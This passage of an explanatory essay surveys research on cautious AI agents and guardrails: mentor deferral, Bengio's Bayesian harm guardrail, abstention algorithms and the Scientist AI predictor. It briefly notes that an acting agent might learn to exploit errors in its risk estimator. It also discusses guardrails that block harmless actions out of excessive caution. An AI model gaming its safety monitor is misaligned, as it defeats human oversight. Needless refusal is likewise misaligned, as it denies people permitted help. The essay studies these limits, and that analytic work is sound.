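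Cohen and Hutter's theorem likewise doesn't distinguish harmful events from harmless ones, so the first burrito on a blue plate counts as unprecedented just as the first poisonous one does. Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, doubted that a method without information about what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still replace other AI techniques. The agent does eventually defer only rarely, but the theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

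In the bandit simulation, the episode ended if the guardrail rejected every option. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may always fit the data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. Their other open problems include how to calculate the posteriors and search for the most cautious theory efficiently, how to work with partial theories when complete ones are too large, and how to turn descriptions of harm in ordinary language into probabilities. The system that estimates the risk will also make errors, which the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit.

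Later work shows that some of the cost of caution is unavoidable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An untried action may lead to paradise, so the agent can't ignore it, but it may also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it. Help from a mentor gets around this, but the paper's guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the average shortfall per step after T steps shrinks like

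1 / T^(1/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the shortfall to about 3% of its initial size when n is 1, but only to about 53% when n is 10.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. An algorithm that always begins by exploring can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything the agent has seen, the agent cannot safely find out which actions would help, and no algorithm can learn to do well. Plaut's cautious algorithm succeeds when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, though its guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

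### A predictor that withholds risky answers

Bengio's group has since made this approach part of Scientist AI, a design for a system that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the system keep a posterior over many theories, favouring simple ones that fit the data, because committing to one theory can make a system wrong and overconfident.

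*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the design further. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which is meant to stop the predictor from simply repeating what people say. This addresses the labeller problem directly, although the paper doesn't give a finished algorithm for sorting the data. Training also never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

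The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. If a harm has a 1% chance when the system stays silent and a 2% chance when it answers, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.70, and the guardrail compares that increase with a threshold. Because the guardrail measures the increase, danger already present in the world doesn't block every answer. But the probabilities approximate the full posterior, which averages the theories according to their weights. The paper allows a safety margin for approximation error, but that margin doesn't let a cautious theory with little weight block an answer on its own, as it could in the 2024 guardrail.

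The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. If at most a fraction R of the predictors in any group are dangerous, and training increases that fraction by a factor of at most C, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, describes the chance as extremely small under the stated conditions. The paper argues that R and C are small but does not measure them in a trained system.

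R is supposed to be small because the theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It excludes harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The theorem also measures danger using the posterior itself, and the paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. A predictor trained on five harmless burritos, with no data about ricin, could satisfy the theorem and still approve a burrito containing ricin.
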